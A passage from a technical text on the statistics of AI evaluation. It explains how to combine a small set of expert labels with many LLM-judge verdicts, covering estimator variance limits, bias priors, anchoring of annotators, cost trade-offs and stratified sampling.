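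A stream also carries forward any mistake about whose opinion counts. On SummEval, adding a language-model judge shifted the model's consensus from the five crowdworkers towards the three experts, although no one had chosen this. Accuracy in predicting a held-out crowdworker's labels fell from 68.9% to 42.3%. An evaluator who wants the experts' score has to anchor the model to expert labels and keep collecting them.

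The model also assumes that raters and judges never change. If a provider updates the judge, the accumulated posterior describes the old version. A simple way to reduce this problem is to use a power prior, which gives older data less weight. For example, multiplying all the old counts by 0.9 every week limits the posterior to ten weeks' worth of data. Chen, Santos and colleagues quote guidance from the US Food and Drug Administration that allows earlier trial data to be down-weighted in a similar way.

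### For and against borrowing

An informative prior helps most when expert labels are very scarce. With only 20 expert labels, the standard error in the running example would be 0.102 from those labels alone. The tuned difference estimator could reduce it to 0.087 at best, and in practice its weight would be estimated too noisily to achieve that. The bias-term prior, which counts the judge's results as equivalent to 83 expert labels, reduces it to 0.045. With 2,000 labels, the same prior would make almost no difference. A prior can also incorporate past evidence, which the difference estimators can't use.

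The main objection is that the interval is only as reliable as the prior. With the same 20 labels and bias term, if the judge's true bias were 15 points, the judge would have about 80% of the weight and the 95% interval would contain the true score only about 5% of the time. One of the judges in the earlier table had a larger bias than that on health answers. The tuned estimator avoids this problem because it makes no assumption about the size of the bias. Bayesian prediction-powered inference, as Hofer and colleagues use it, also avoids it because its weak priors contain almost no information about the judge.

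A Bayesian can reply that the guarantee holds on average. If the biases of the judges used over the years follow the prior, 95% of the intervals will contain the true score, with the failures concentrated among the judges with the most extreme biases. This standard is coherent, but it requires enough validations to know how judge biases are distributed, and it doesn't ensure a fair score for any particular model.

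A more practical reply is to use the prior only to choose the interval's width, so that its coverage doesn't depend on the prior. In *FAB-PPI*, Cortinovis and Caron (2025) put a prior on the judge's bias. Among the intervals that have the required coverage for every possible bias, they choose the one with the smallest average width under that prior. The interval is narrower than the usual one if the prior is good and wider if it is bad, but it keeps the required coverage either way. As with the usual interval, this coverage relies on a large-sample approximation.

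They recommend the *horseshoe prior*, which has a sharp peak at zero bias and tails that fall off slowly. This shape suits a judge that is usually accurate but sometimes badly wrong. In simulations with 200 labels, both the horseshoe prior and a normal prior gave narrower intervals than the tuned estimator when the bias was small. As the bias grew, the normal prior's intervals widened without limit, while the horseshoe prior's intervals returned to the width of the tuned estimator's.

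On three real datasets, covering proteins, galaxies and forests, the method reduced both the error and the interval width while keeping similar coverage. On the gene data, where the predictions are heavily biased, the horseshoe version matched the usual method. For one of two quantities in the census data, where the bias was moderate, it did worse than the alternatives when there were few labels. The same may happen with the running example's judge, whose measured bias of five points is large enough to matter but only 1.6 standard errors from zero.

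## When the combined estimate beats either source alone

An evaluator with both kinds of rating could report the experts' average, the judge's average or a combination. In the running example, the tuned difference estimator combined 200 expert labels with ten thousand verdicts and was about as precise as the average of 276 expert labels. The verdicts therefore added about as much precision as 76 more labels would have, and a million verdicts would have added only as much as 78. This gain is limited by how well a verdict predicts the expert label of the same output.

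### The ceiling on the gain over experts alone

The *correlation* ρ between labels and verdicts is their covariance divided by the product of their standard deviations. It is 0 if they are unrelated and 1 or −1 if one determines the other. Its square is the share of the labels' variance that the verdicts explain, which is 0.105² / (0.21 × 0.1875) = 0.28 in the running example. Putting ρ² into the tuned estimator's variance formula gives

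gain = effective sample size / n = 1 / [1 − ρ² / (1 + n/N)].

As the judged set grows, n/N approaches zero and the gain approaches 1 / (1 − ρ²), which is 1.39 here. A thousand verdicts would make the 200 labels as informative as 261 labels alone, and no number of verdicts could raise that figure above 278. In that limit, a twofold gain requires a correlation of 0.71, and a tenfold gain requires about 0.95.

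A more sophisticated formula would not raise this ceiling. *Limits to Scalable Evaluation at the Frontier* (Dorner, Nastl and Hardt, 2025) proves that, for yes-or-no ratings, no unbiased estimator using only the paired sample and the extra verdicts has a lower variance than the tuned estimator with its ideal weight. This result holds for any number of labels and any error rates. A similar proof by Chen and colleagues covers large samples.

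An estimator can still do better if it has other information, such as the text of the outputs or the judge's error rates from an earlier study. Von Däniken, Deriu and colleagues (2022) show how much knowing the error rates can help in *On the Effectiveness of Automated Metrics for Text Generation Systems*. They combined human and automatic ratings in a Bayesian model, and suggested using the posterior from one automatic metric as the prior for the next. They calculated that 2,500 human ratings plus 10,000 from a metric that is right 70% of the time could detect a two-point difference between systems, which would take 5,000 human ratings without the metric.

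The figures behind that gain of about two match the formula for a judge whose error rates are already known, in which each verdict counts as ρ² labels. At a true score of 0.5, such a metric has a ρ² of 0.16, so 2,500 ratings and 10,000 verdicts are equivalent to 2,500 + 0.16 × 10,000 = 4,100 labels. An evaluator who had to learn the error rates from the same 2,500 ratings would get the equivalent of about 2,870 labels, and the gain could not exceed 1.19 however many verdicts were added.

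### Agreement and correlation

A judge's agreement rate with experts is a poor guide to how much its verdicts will improve the combined estimate, just as it is a poor guide to the judge's bias. Suppose 95% of outputs are good and a judge passes a random 95% without reading them. It agrees with the experts on 0.95² + 0.05² = 90.5% of outputs and has no bias, but its verdicts carry no information about which outputs are good. Dorner and colleagues proved that such a judge exists for every agreement rate of at least 50% and below 100%.

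The table applies the formula to judges from the earlier sections. The student-feedback row uses the typical error rates given there and a bad-feedback rate of 7.5%.

| Judge | Source | Agreement | Bias (points) | ρ² | 200 labels worth at most |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Student feedback | Jain and colleagues | 91% | +1.9 | 0.06 | 212 |
| Statute law | *Beyond Case Law* | 88% | −9.9 | 0.57 | 468 |
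| Running example | – | 81% | +5.0 | 0.28 | 278 |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash, health | Rao and Callison-Burch | 80% | +0.2 | 0.35 | 306 |

The statute-law judge is the most useful, despite having the largest bias. It is consistently too strict, so the answers it passes are almost always good, and the paired sample can correct this consistent error. Gemini is the least useful, despite having the highest agreement, because its errors cancel out in its average but are hard to predict for any single output.

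Youden's J is a better guide than agreement. Dorner and colleagues proved that, for a judge better than chance,

4θ(1 − θ)J² ≤ ρ² ≤ J.

With J = 0.5 and θ = 0.70, ρ² is between 0.21 and 0.50, so the maximum effective sample size from 200 labels is between 253 and 400. In their tests, the gains were much closer to the lower bound. An evaluator with the full two-by-two table can calculate ρ² directly and doesn't need the bounds.

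### Why a strong model is hard to judge cheaply

A judge that passes everything has an agreement rate equal to the true score. A judge with no higher agreement than that can still help, depending on which answers it gets wrong. Dorner and colleagues proved that if agreement is at least 50% but no higher than the true score, ρ² is at most one half, so the judge can at most double the value of the expert labels.

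A short derivation shows where the factor of two comes from. Replace each verdict with r, the share of outputs with that verdict that experts accept, which is 0.84 for a pass and 0.28 for a fail. An output with value r is good with probability r, so predicting its label as r gives an average squared error of r(1 − r). Now suppose someone guesses "good" with probability r instead. The guess is wrong with probability 2r(1 − r), and the average of this over all outputs is the judge's *soft error*. The variance that the verdicts leave unexplained is half the soft error, so

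largest gain = θ(1 − θ) / (soft error / 2) = 2θ × (1 − θ) / soft error.

The fraction compares the model's failure rate with the judge's error rate. If the judge errs at least as often as the model fails, the gain is at most 2θ, which can't exceed 2. In the running example, the judge's soft error is 30.2% and the model's failure rate is 30%, so the gain is 1.4 × 0.30 / 0.302 = 1.39.

The judge's plain agreement in that example is 81%, well above the true score of 70%. The yes-or-no theorem therefore does not apply, but the gain is still far below two. The theorem gives an upper limit that most judges don't reach.

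A good judge of a mediocre model can exceed the limit easily. Take a judge with a sensitivity and specificity of 0.95, and let the model improve:

| True score | ρ² | Largest gain |
|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.81 | 5.3 |
| 0.70 | 0.78 | 4.6 |
| 0.90 | 0.61 | 2.5 |
| 0.95 | 0.45 | 1.8 |
| 0.99 | 0.14 | 1.2 |

The judge's error rates are the same in every row. But as bad outputs become rarer, good outputs make up a larger share of those the judge fails, so a fail is weaker evidence that an output is bad. This matters less because a better model also needs fewer labels for the same precision. At a true score of 0.99, 200 labels alone give a standard error of only 0.7 points.

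Shared mistakes lower the limit further. Suppose the judge checks yes-or-no questions by answering them itself, and the model is right whenever the judge is right. Then whenever the model is wrong, the judge gives the same wrong answer and marks the model's answer correct. Dorner and colleagues proved that if such a judge is right more than half the time, ρ² is at most 1/9 and the gain is at most 1.125.

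### Tests of the factor-two limit

Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain for real models on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge. Each judge answered the questions and marked a model's answer correct if the two matched. The judges were GPT-4, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3 70B, and the models they judged included those three, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3.1 405B. The gain was below two in all these cases, often far below. It exceeded two only when the strong judges assessed Llama 2 7B, a much weaker model.

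MT-Bench is closer to ordinary judging because GPT-4 compared two models' replies and the labels were experts' majority votes. The gain stayed below two for all six models tested, though it sometimes came close. On TruthfulQA, it also stayed below two, even when the strongest model judged the weakest.

All these models date from 2024 or earlier, so the measured gains are weak evidence of the gain from a current judge. The theorem does not depend on any particular model, though. A newer judge raises the gain only if it improves relative to the model it judges, and evaluators usually want to test the newest models.

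Its main assumption is that the judge errs at least as often as the model fails. This is a natural assumption on MMLU, where judging an answer requires knowing the answer. It can fail when checking an answer is much easier than producing one, or when a developer has enough data to train a specialised judge. The statute-law judge agreed with the humans on 88% of answers, while only 72% of answers were acceptable, which is why its ceiling is 2.3. The gain can also be large when a frontier model judges the small, cheap models that companies deploy.

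Splitting the outputs into groups might also get around the limit, since a judge that is weaker overall may be stronger on some subjects. Dorner and colleagues checked the 57 subjects of MMLU separately. When GPT-4 judged the stronger Claude 3.5 Sonnet or Llama 3.1 405B, no subject had a gain above two. When the stronger models judged GPT-4, the gain exceeded two on six subjects with Claude as the judge and on one with Llama. These gains are relative to labels sampled from the same subject, so they exclude any savings from choosing which outputs to label.

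Graded verdicts help more reliably. The gain rose consistently when the judge, Llama 3.1 405B, gave the probability it assigned to the model's answer instead of a pass or fail. The gain stayed below two for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro, and slightly exceeded two for Llama 3 70B, which was about five points less accurate than the judge. The soft-error formula also applies here, with r as the acceptance rate at each score. If the judge's soft error is half the model's failure rate, the limit on the gain rises from two to four.

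### When experts disagree with one another

No judge can predict the part of an expert's label that depends on which expert happened to give it. Chaganty and colleagues separated this noise from real differences in quality. Let γ be the variance between people rating the same output, divided by the variance in average rating between outputs, and let R be the correlation between the judge and the average human rating. The largest gain is then

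(1 + γ) / (1 − R² + γ).

Even a judge that matched the average opinion perfectly would have a gain of only (1 + γ) / γ. On the question-answering and summary tasks, γ was mostly around 1, which caps the gain at about two. The real metrics were far from perfect, so the measured gains were only 1.08 to 1.15, which reduced the number of human labels needed by 7% to 13%. For one question-answering system, ROUGE's correlation with the human ratings was 0.31. It gave low scores to bad answers, but also to many good answers with unexpected wording.

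In *DistressBench*, a more recent example, clinicians agreed at a kappa of 0.64. If two experts give yes-or-no labels and accept the same share of outputs, their kappa equals their correlation. Using a second clinician as the judge would then give a gain of 1 / (1 − 0.64²) = 1.7. A judge that perfectly predicted the average clinician's view would have a gain of 1 / (1 − 0.64) = 2.8. When labels are this noisy, even an excellent automated judge might not greatly reduce the number of expert labels needed.

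Clearer instructions can reduce the noise. When Chaganty and colleagues asked people to edit a summary until it was acceptable, instead of rating its overall quality from 1 to 3, γ fell from 1.00 to 0.36. The new task also measures something slightly different, so the evaluator has to decide whether the amount of editing is what they want to measure.

### Five thousand verdicts for a retrieval system

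A mediocre automated judge can contribute little, as *The RAT* showed when it added GPT-4o-mini's verdicts to 200 human-labelled outputs. The test evaluated Apertus 8B, an open model that answered questions using retrieved documents. It estimated both *task success*, the share of correct answers, and *policy adherence*, the share of cases in which the model either answered correctly after a successful search or declined to answer after a failed one.

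| Verdicts added | Task success: interval width | Task success: mean error | Policy adherence: interval width | Policy adherence: mean error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.125 | 0.023 | 0.094 | 0.017 |
| 500 | 0.118 | 0.024 | 0.084 | 0.017 |
| 5,000 | 0.115 | 0.023 | 0.080 | 0.017 |

The correlation formula predicts the task-success result well. The judge passed 88% of correct answers but also 43% of wrong ones, and about 30% of the answers were correct, so ρ² is 0.17. With 5,000 verdicts, the interval should narrow from 0.125 to 0.114, and it narrowed to 0.115. Getting the same precision from expert labels alone would take about 235 labels. For policy adherence, it would take about 275 labels to match the narrower interval.

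The mean errors fell by only 1% and 2%, although the narrower intervals imply drops of about 8% and 15%. The discrepancy may be due to chance, or the model may have become slightly overconfident. In either case, the 5,000 verdicts did not visibly improve accuracy.

### Using the text as well as the verdict

A newer judge is not always better. In *Do More Predictions Improve Statistical Inference?*, Xu and Sun (2026) asked GPT-5.2 to pick the better answer in 39,716 Chatbot Arena contests, excluding ties. It agreed with the human voters on 68% of them. They then estimated the win rate of one older model, GPT-4-1106-Preview, which had won 76% of its 5,360 contests. On these, GPT-5.2 agreed with the voters 72% of the time, but the correlation between its picks and theirs was only 0.18. The largest possible gain is therefore a factor of 1 / (1 − 0.18²), or about 3%.

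Picking GPT-4-1106-Preview as the winner every time, without reading any answers, would have matched the voters' choice in 76% of the contests. Public votes are noisy, and one person's choice between two decent answers may be nearly unpredictable, so the low correlation doesn't necessarily mean that GPT-5.2 judges badly.

Xu and Sun's remedy is *filtered prediction-powered inference*, which uses the judge only on outputs where its verdicts seem informative. It sets the verdict to zero everywhere else, in both the paired sample and the large set, so the two averages still cancel and a fixed filter adds no bias. In their simplest example, the label rises steadily with some feature of the output, while the prediction is high at both extremes of the feature and low in the middle. Label and prediction are uncorrelated over the whole range, but keeping only the upper half, where both rise, reduces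 the variance by up to 16%.

In general, the filter should keep the outputs for which the prediction and the average label are both above or both below their overall averages. Xu and Sun proved that this filter beats the tuned estimator whenever it keeps some outputs and drops others, provided that the prediction isn't negatively correlated with the label overall. The evaluator has to learn the filter from labelled outputs. This is easier than predicting the label, because the evaluator only has to judge whether the average label is above or below its overall average, but mistakes are still possible near that boundary. Learning the filter on one part of the labels and estimating the score on the rest avoids most of the technical conditions, but leaves fewer labels for the estimate.

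For the arena contests, the researchers trained a classifier to predict from the text whether GPT-5.2 and the voter would agree. They then tested combinations of 100 to 500 votes with 1,000 or 2,000 further GPT-5.2 verdicts, drawing 1,000 samples for each combination. The filtered estimator had the smallest error in every setting, while the tuned estimator barely improved on using the votes alone.

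This is consistent with the optimality theorem, which covers only estimators that ignore the text. But it is unclear whether the improvement comes from the judge or from the text. In one of Xu and Sun's simulations, outputs belonged to four equally common categories with average labels of −2, −1, 5 and 10, and the filter for one set of predictions kept only the last category. By their formula, this cuts the variance by two thirds. But the prediction is the same for every output in a category, so after filtering it only marks which outputs belong to the last one. Averaging the labels by category, without any predictions, would cut the variance by 96%. The arena test compared the filter with the human average and the two standard estimators, but not with a prediction of the vote from the text alone.

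*Design-based supervised learning* uses such information more directly. It fits a model g that predicts the expert label from the verdict and other known facts, and gives every output a corrected label:

g + (expert label − g) / (probability that an expert labels this output).

Outputs without an expert label keep the prediction g. The method divides the data into parts and predicts each part with a model trained on the others, so that g is not fitted to the labels it will correct. For a simple random sample, the average of the corrected labels is the difference estimator with g in place of the raw verdict.

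Audinet de Pieuchon, Daoud and colleagues (2025) compared design-based supervised learning with prediction-powered inference on four text collections in *Benchmarking Debiasing Methods for LLM-based Parameter Estimates*. BERT, Phi-4, DeepSeek V3 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet supplied the automatic ratings. Both methods had smaller errors on average than expert labels alone, and design-based supervised learning usually had the smallest. On a collection of misinformation articles, however, it did worse than expert labels alone at every sample size. The researchers ruled out poor convergence and could not link the failure to how well the experts and models agreed. One remaining possible cause is that the method divides by the labelling probability, which can make estimates unstable.

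The benchmark estimated regression coefficients, which are harder to estimate precisely than an average score, so its ranking of methods may not apply to average scores. *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) also reports that the better method varies by setting. It extends the design-based approach to unreliable human labels by having adjudicators review a random subset of them and adding a second correction of the same kind.

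### The cost of estimating the weight

With few labels, the error in the estimated weight can cost more than the judge contributes. Mani, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *No Free Lunch*, calculated this cost exactly for an unlimited number of verdicts. If labels and verdicts follow a normal distribution, the result simplifies to

variance relative to labels alone = 1 − ρ² + (1 + ρ²) / (n − 1).

The last term accounts for the error added by estimating the weight. The estimator beats the labels alone only if the correlation, ignoring its sign, is above 1 / √(n − 2). The table applies the formula to three judges, and values above 1 mean that the judge makes the estimate worse. The figures are approximate because yes-or-no ratings are not normally distributed.

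| Labels | Random judge | GPT-5.2 on arena votes | Running example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1.05 | 1.02 | 0.79 |
| 50 | 1.02 | 0.99 | 0.75 |
| 200 | 1.01 | 0.97 | 0.73 |

The losses are small even with a useless judge. GPT-5.2 would start to help at about 33 labels, and the judge in the running example at about six.

A more serious problem is that the evaluator won't see the loss, because the usual formula treats the estimated weight as if it were fixed in advance. The evaluator chose that weight to make the variance look small on the same labels, so the calculated variance is always below the one for labels alone, even when the real variance is higher. Mani and colleagues showed this on protein structure data, using AlphaFold predictions that had a correlation of 0.81 with the labels. With 20 labels, the tuned intervals were much narrower than those from labels alone, but they had only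 87% coverage, which was lower than the coverage of the wider intervals.

*Cross-fitting* avoids this. The evaluator splits the labels in half, estimates the weight on each half, applies it to the other half, and averages the two results. The estimate is then exactly unbiased, and in the protein test its coverage matched that of the labels alone. However, the weight is noisier because each half has only n/2 labels. For normal data, the minimum correlation rises to 1 / √(n/2 − 2), which is 0.35 for 20 labels and 0.10 for 200. Cross-fitting generally had a larger error than the simpler version in the protein tests, so the evaluator gives up some accuracy for a more reliable interval.

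With very few labels, the choice of method depends on what the evaluator is willing to assume about the judge. Mani and colleagues compared methods on a yes-or-no example, using a range of plausible pass rates and error rates. No method was best across the whole range with 20 labels, but the cross-fitted tuned estimator was with 50.

### Comparison with the judge alone

With a large judged set, the combined estimate is more accurate than the judge's average once its standard error is smaller than the judge's bias, which happens when

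n > θ(1 − θ)(1 − ρ²) / bias².

This is 1 − ρ² times the break-even point for experts alone. In the running example, the break-even point falls from 84 labels to 61 for a five-point bias, and from 525 to 378 for a two-point bias.

With 200 labels, the combined estimate has a standard error of 2.8 points, so the judge alone would be better if its bias were below about 2.7 points. The bias estimated from the paired sample is five points, with a standard error of three. The true bias could plausibly be one point or nine, so the evaluator can't tell whether it is below 2.7.

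Collecting more labels does not resolve this. The variance of the measured bias is Var(y − v) / n, while the variance of the combined estimate, with a very large judged set, is the minimum of Var(y − λv) / n over all weights λ. The bias corresponds to a weight of 1, so its standard error can never be smaller than that of the combined estimate. The evaluator in the running example would need about 1,875 labels to measure the bias to within one point, and with that many labels the combined estimate would have a standard error of 0.9 points. An evaluator with enough labels to show that the judge's bias is negligible therefore has no need to rely on the judge's average alone.

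Using the judge alone whenever its measured bias is not significantly different from zero can produce a narrow interval that misses the true score. In the running example, the measured bias of five points is not significant at the usual 5% level, so an evaluator following this rule would report 0.77 with an interval less than two points wide. If the real bias is five points, the rule would choose the judge about 63% of the time, and the interval would then almost never contain the true score. Mani and colleagues note a similar weakness in research on combining biased and unbiased estimates, where methods that estimate the bias from the data do badly when the bias is about as large as the sampling error.

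Using the judge alone is reasonable only if there are very few labels and evidence from outside the paired sample bounds the judge's bias. Even then, an estimate with a prior on the bias term is better, because it also uses the labels and its interval allows for the bias that the outside evidence could not rule out.

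## Deciding how many outputs the experts label, and which

When experts label 200 randomly drawn outputs, the judge in the running example can add at most as much precision as 78 more expert labels would. An evaluator who is still planning can gain precision in other ways, such as dividing the money differently between experts and judge or choosing which outputs the experts label. These work only if the way of drawing and labelling the outputs keeps the estimate unbiased.

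### Drawing the outputs

The evaluator has to know each output's chance of being picked for expert labelling. In the simplest design, the evaluator lists all the outputs of interest and uses software to pick 200 at random, so every output has the same chance. Unequal chances also work if the evaluator records them and none is zero, because the evaluator can then give more weight to labels from outputs that were less likely to be picked.

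In a convenience sample, such as the first 200 outputs in a log or the ones that users complained about, each output's chance of being selected is unknown, so weighting cannot correct the sample's bias. Kim (2026), in *Augmenting Human Evaluation with LLM Judges*, writes that people validating judges commonly use such samples, check the agreement rate and then discard the human labels. If the outputs had been drawn at random, the same labels could have been used in the estimate. Missing labels cause a similar problem, because if busy experts skip the longest replies, the sample represents only the shorter ones.

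*How AI Models Manage Epistemic Authority* (2026), a study of how models respond when users disagree with them, used a sounder design. One expert labelled a stratified random sample of 320 responses that covered all the models, tasks and domains. A second expert labelled 100 of them without seeing the first expert's labels or the judge's. On the finest distinction, the judge agreed with the first expert at a kappa of 0.52 and the two experts agreed at 0.54, so much of the judge's apparent error was the kind of disagreement that also occurs between experts. The set that both experts label should be only as large as is needed to measure their agreement, because labelling a new output adds more to the estimate than labelling the same output twice.

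### Hiding the verdict from the experts

Experts who see the judge's verdict before giving their own tend to stay close to it, an effect called *anchoring*. Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, tested this effect with 410 crowdworkers, who marked which themes appeared in excerpts from community conversations. Five workers labelled each excerpt, and the majority decided. Without suggestions, the majority agreed with 40% of the labels that GPT-4 had chosen. When the workers saw GPT-4's labels first, the majority agreed with 81% to 87%, even when the workers were told that the suggestions came from an AI. GPT-4's measured performance (its F1 score, where 1 is perfect) rose from 0.47 to 0.79, although its labels were the same. The suggestions didn't save the workers any time.

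These were crowdworkers on a subjective task, and experts may resist suggestions better, but even moderate anchoring would distort the results. Suppose the experts in the running example saw the judge's verdicts and adopted them in half of the 38 cases where they would otherwise have disagreed. They would then accept 145 outputs instead of 140, and the squared correlation between labels and verdicts, ρ², would rise from 0.28 to 0.57. The tuned estimate would move from 0.711 to 0.740, and its interval would narrow by a quarter. The judge would seem more accurate and the estimate more precise only because the experts had adopted some of the judge's verdicts.

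The experts should therefore label first. In *WhoSaidIt* (2026), a multilingual annotation project, annotators saw the model's output only after making their own judgement. An expert then reviewed cases where the annotators and the model disagreed, and found some that the annotators had missed. Such a review can improve a dataset, but it can bias an estimate because it catches human errors only where the judge disagreed, which pulls the labels towards the judge. An evaluator who wants to correct errors should also review a random sample of the cases where the annotators and the judge agreed.

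Blind labels can be inconsistent. *How (not) to Incorporate Humans into LLM-evaluation?*, an essay on evaluation practice, points out that experts grading long answers alone interpret the instructions differently and revise their criteria as they go. Practice on outputs outside the sample can remove some of this inconsistency beforehand. Shuffling the sample also helps, because any drift in standards then affects all kinds of output equally. Shuffling is essential if the design includes extra outputs that the judge marked as failing, since a batch of only those would reveal the judge's verdict to the experts.

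The labels in the estimate must also be separate from the labels used to improve the judge. If an evaluator rewrites the judge's prompt until the judge's average score on the 200 labelled outputs matches the experts' 0.70, the measured bias will be zero by construction. If the judge is still three points too lenient on new outputs, the difference estimator will then be three points too high. The evaluator can avoid this by tuning the judge on a separate batch of perhaps 50 labelled outputs. These can be deliberately difficult cases because they aren't used in the estimate.

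### Dividing a budget between experts and judge

Let N now count all the judged outputs, including the paired sample, and let σ² be the variance of an expert label. The variance of the tuned estimator with its best weight can then be written as

variance = σ² [(1 − ρ²)/n + ρ²/N].

The automated verdicts explain a share ρ² of the variance in the expert labels. The sampling error from that share shrinks as the total number of outputs, N, grows, while the error from the remaining variance shrinks only as the experts label more outputs, n.

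If a label costs E and a verdict costs J, the total cost is En + JN. Doubling the budget doubles both n and N and halves the variance, so cost times variance depends only on the ratio r = N/n:

cost × variance = σ² [E(1 − ρ²) + Jρ² + J(1 − ρ²)r + Eρ²/r].

The third term rises with r and the fourth falls. Their product is constant, so their sum is smallest when they are equal, which gives

N/n = √[ρ²/(1 − ρ²) × E/J].

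In the running example, with expert labels 1,000 times dearer than verdicts, this is √(0.389 × 1,000), or about 20 verdicts per label. The cost of reaching a given precision, as a share of the cost with experts alone, is then

[√(1 − ρ²) + √(ρ² J/E)]² = 0.75.

Using the judge saves about 25% of the money. Free verdicts would save only 28%, so a cheaper judge would save little more. The number of verdicts per label doesn't need to be exact, since any number from 7 to 60 costs at most 3% more than the best one.

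A price ratio of 1,000 is realistic, since it was about 1,600 for the school essays that Dev and colleagues priced. But if the evaluator has to generate new outputs for the judge, the price of each verdict includes generating them, which can be expensive for a system that works for hours on each task.

The judge isn't worth its price if the cost share above exceeds 1, which happens when

E/J < ρ² / [1 − √(1 − ρ²)]².

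For a weak judge, the right-hand side is roughly 4/ρ². The table applies the formulas to judges from earlier sections.

| Judge and task | ρ² | Judge pays if a label costs at least | Best verdicts per label at 1,000 to 1 | Saving at 1,000 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2, arena votes | 0.03 | about 120 verdicts | 6 | 2% |
| Student feedback | 0.06 | 65 verdicts | 8 | 4% |
| GPT-4o-mini, task success in *The RAT* | 0.17 | 21 verdicts | 14 | 15% |
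| Running example | 0.28 | 12 verdicts | 20 | 25% |
| Statute law | 0.57 | 5 verdicts | 36 | 54% |

The savings leave out the cost of writing and testing the judge's prompt, which could easily exceed 2% or 4% of a small budget.

Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, derived the corresponding rule for the untuned difference estimator. The rule depends on the average squared gap between label and verdict, which is 0.19 in the running example, compared with a label variance of 0.21. This gives about 10 verdicts per label and a saving of only 8%, so tuning the weight matters for the budget as well. Their cutoff for dropping the judge is also too high, because they compare the judge with a design that labels every output and still pays for the verdicts. In the running example, the cutoff would keep the judge until a verdict cost 10.5% as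 much as a label, but the untuned estimator starts to lose money at 2.5%.

### Planning for a target precision

Sometimes the evaluator starts from a required precision instead of a budget. Kim begins with n*, the number of labels that an ordinary calculation would demand without a judge, and asks how many human reviews achieve the same precision with one. Setting the variance formula equal to σ²/n* and solving for n gives

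n = (1 − ρ²) / (1/n* − ρ²/N).

With n* = 200 and a ρ² of 0.7, 2,000 judge verdicts reduce the number of expert labels needed from 200 to 65. With only 400 verdicts the number is 93, so 400 are enough for a team that can get 100 labels. As verdicts are added, n approaches a minimum of n*(1 − ρ²), which is 60 here. For the judge in the running example, the same target takes 145 labels with 10,000 verdicts, and the minimum is 144.

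ρ² is the weak point of this calculation because it has to be estimated from a pilot or past data. With 50 pilot labels, an observed value of 0.28 is compatible with true values from about 0.09 to 0.50. An evaluator who planned with 0.50 would collect 101 expert labels and expect the precision of 200 expert labels used alone. If the true value were 0.28, the estimate would be only as precise as one from 140. Kim recommends planning with a deliberately low value, or checking how the required number of labels, n, changes over a plausible range of ρ².

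### Labelling some groups more heavily

So far, every output has had the same chance of being in the sample. If the judge sorts outputs into groups, and expert labels vary much more in some groups than in others, sampling this way wastes labels on groups where experts nearly always give the same label.

Suppose the evaluator divides the outputs into strata, draws n_h labels at random within stratum h, and adds up each stratum's average label times its share W_h of all outputs. If S_h is the standard deviation of the labels within the stratum, then

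variance = sum of W_h² S_h² / n_h.

One more label in stratum h lowers the variance by about W_h² S_h² / n_h². If this reduction were larger in one stratum than in another, moving a label there from the other would lower the variance, so the best allocation makes the reduction equal in all strata. The number of labels in each stratum should therefore be proportional to W_h × S_h, a rule called *Neyman allocation*.

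In the running example, the standard deviation is 0.37 among passed outputs and 0.45 among failed ones, so the best split gives the failed outputs 54 of the 200 labels instead of 46. This reduces the variance by less than 1%.

Rare failures are different. Suppose 1% of a model's outputs are dangerous. A judge flags 3% of outputs, and 30% of the flagged ones really are dangerous. The dangerous outputs that the judge flags then make up 0.9% of all outputs, and the ones it misses make up 0.1%. About 1 in 1,000 unflagged outputs is therefore dangerous.

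| Stratum | Share of outputs | Failure rate | Standard deviation | Share × deviation | Best share of labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 3% | 30% | 0.458 | 0.0137 | 31% |
| Not flagged | 97% | 0.1% | 0.032 | 0.0311 | 69% |

The next table compares ways of spending 200 labels, treating the flagged share as known, which is nearly true with 10,000 verdicts.

| Design | Flagged outputs labelled | Standard error (points) | Worth in random labels |
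|---|---|---|---|
| Random sample, no judge | about 6 | 0.70 | 200 |
| Random sample, split by verdict | about 6 | 0.60 | 271 |
| 31% of labels on flagged outputs | 61 | 0.32 | about 980 |
| 50% on flagged outputs | 100 | 0.34 | about 850 |
| 90% on flagged outputs | 180 | 0.70 | 200 |

Putting 31% of the labels on flagged outputs cuts the variance by a factor of about five. When the labels are a random sample, the same judge cuts it by a factor of only 1.36, because the ceiling from the previous section then applies. The 61 flagged outputs contain about 18 failures, compared with about two in a random sample.

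In the last row, the experts label only 20 unflagged outputs, and the uncertainty about missed failures cancels the whole gain from labelling more of the flagged ones. Labelling only flagged outputs would be worse still, because the estimate would be 0.9% however many dangerous outputs the judge had missed.

The right split depends on failure rates the evaluator doesn't know in advance, but a wrong guess only makes the estimate less precise and doesn't bias it. If 0.5% of the unflagged outputs were failures, the 31% design would still beat random sampling, though by a factor of 1.8 instead of 4.9. A single failure among the 139 unflagged labels would raise the estimate by 0.7 percentage points, since each of those labels represents 0.7% of all outputs. Most samples will contain no such failure, and the usual variance formula will then wrongly assign zero variance to the unflagged stratum.

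The same principle applies to the difference estimators, except that the relevant variation is in the gap between label and verdict, not in the labels. Kim worked out a case with two groups of 500 outputs, in which ρ² was 0.8 in one and 0.3 in the other. To match 200 labels without a judge, the best design needed 33 labels in the first group and 61 in the second, 94 in total. By the same formula, equal sampling would need 101. Across the cases that Kim tried, unequal sampling saved at most 12.9%, and barely 2% when the two values were 0.6 and 0.3. These savings are small because Kim assumed that the labels vary equally in both groups, which isn't true in the rare-failure case.

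### Strata from the judge's score

When the judge gives a probability, the evaluator can use score ranges as the strata and predict each one's variability from the judge's confidence. Fisch and colleagues did this with ten equal-sized strata in *Stratified Prediction-Powered Inference for Hybrid Language Model Evaluation*. They proved that if sampling is proportional to stratum size, the stratified estimator never has a higher large-sample variance than the unstratified tuned estimator. They also allocated labels in proportion to each stratum's size times the predicted standard deviation of the gap between the expert's label and the judge's verdict. A badly calibrated judge makes this allocation inefficient, but the estimate stays valid.

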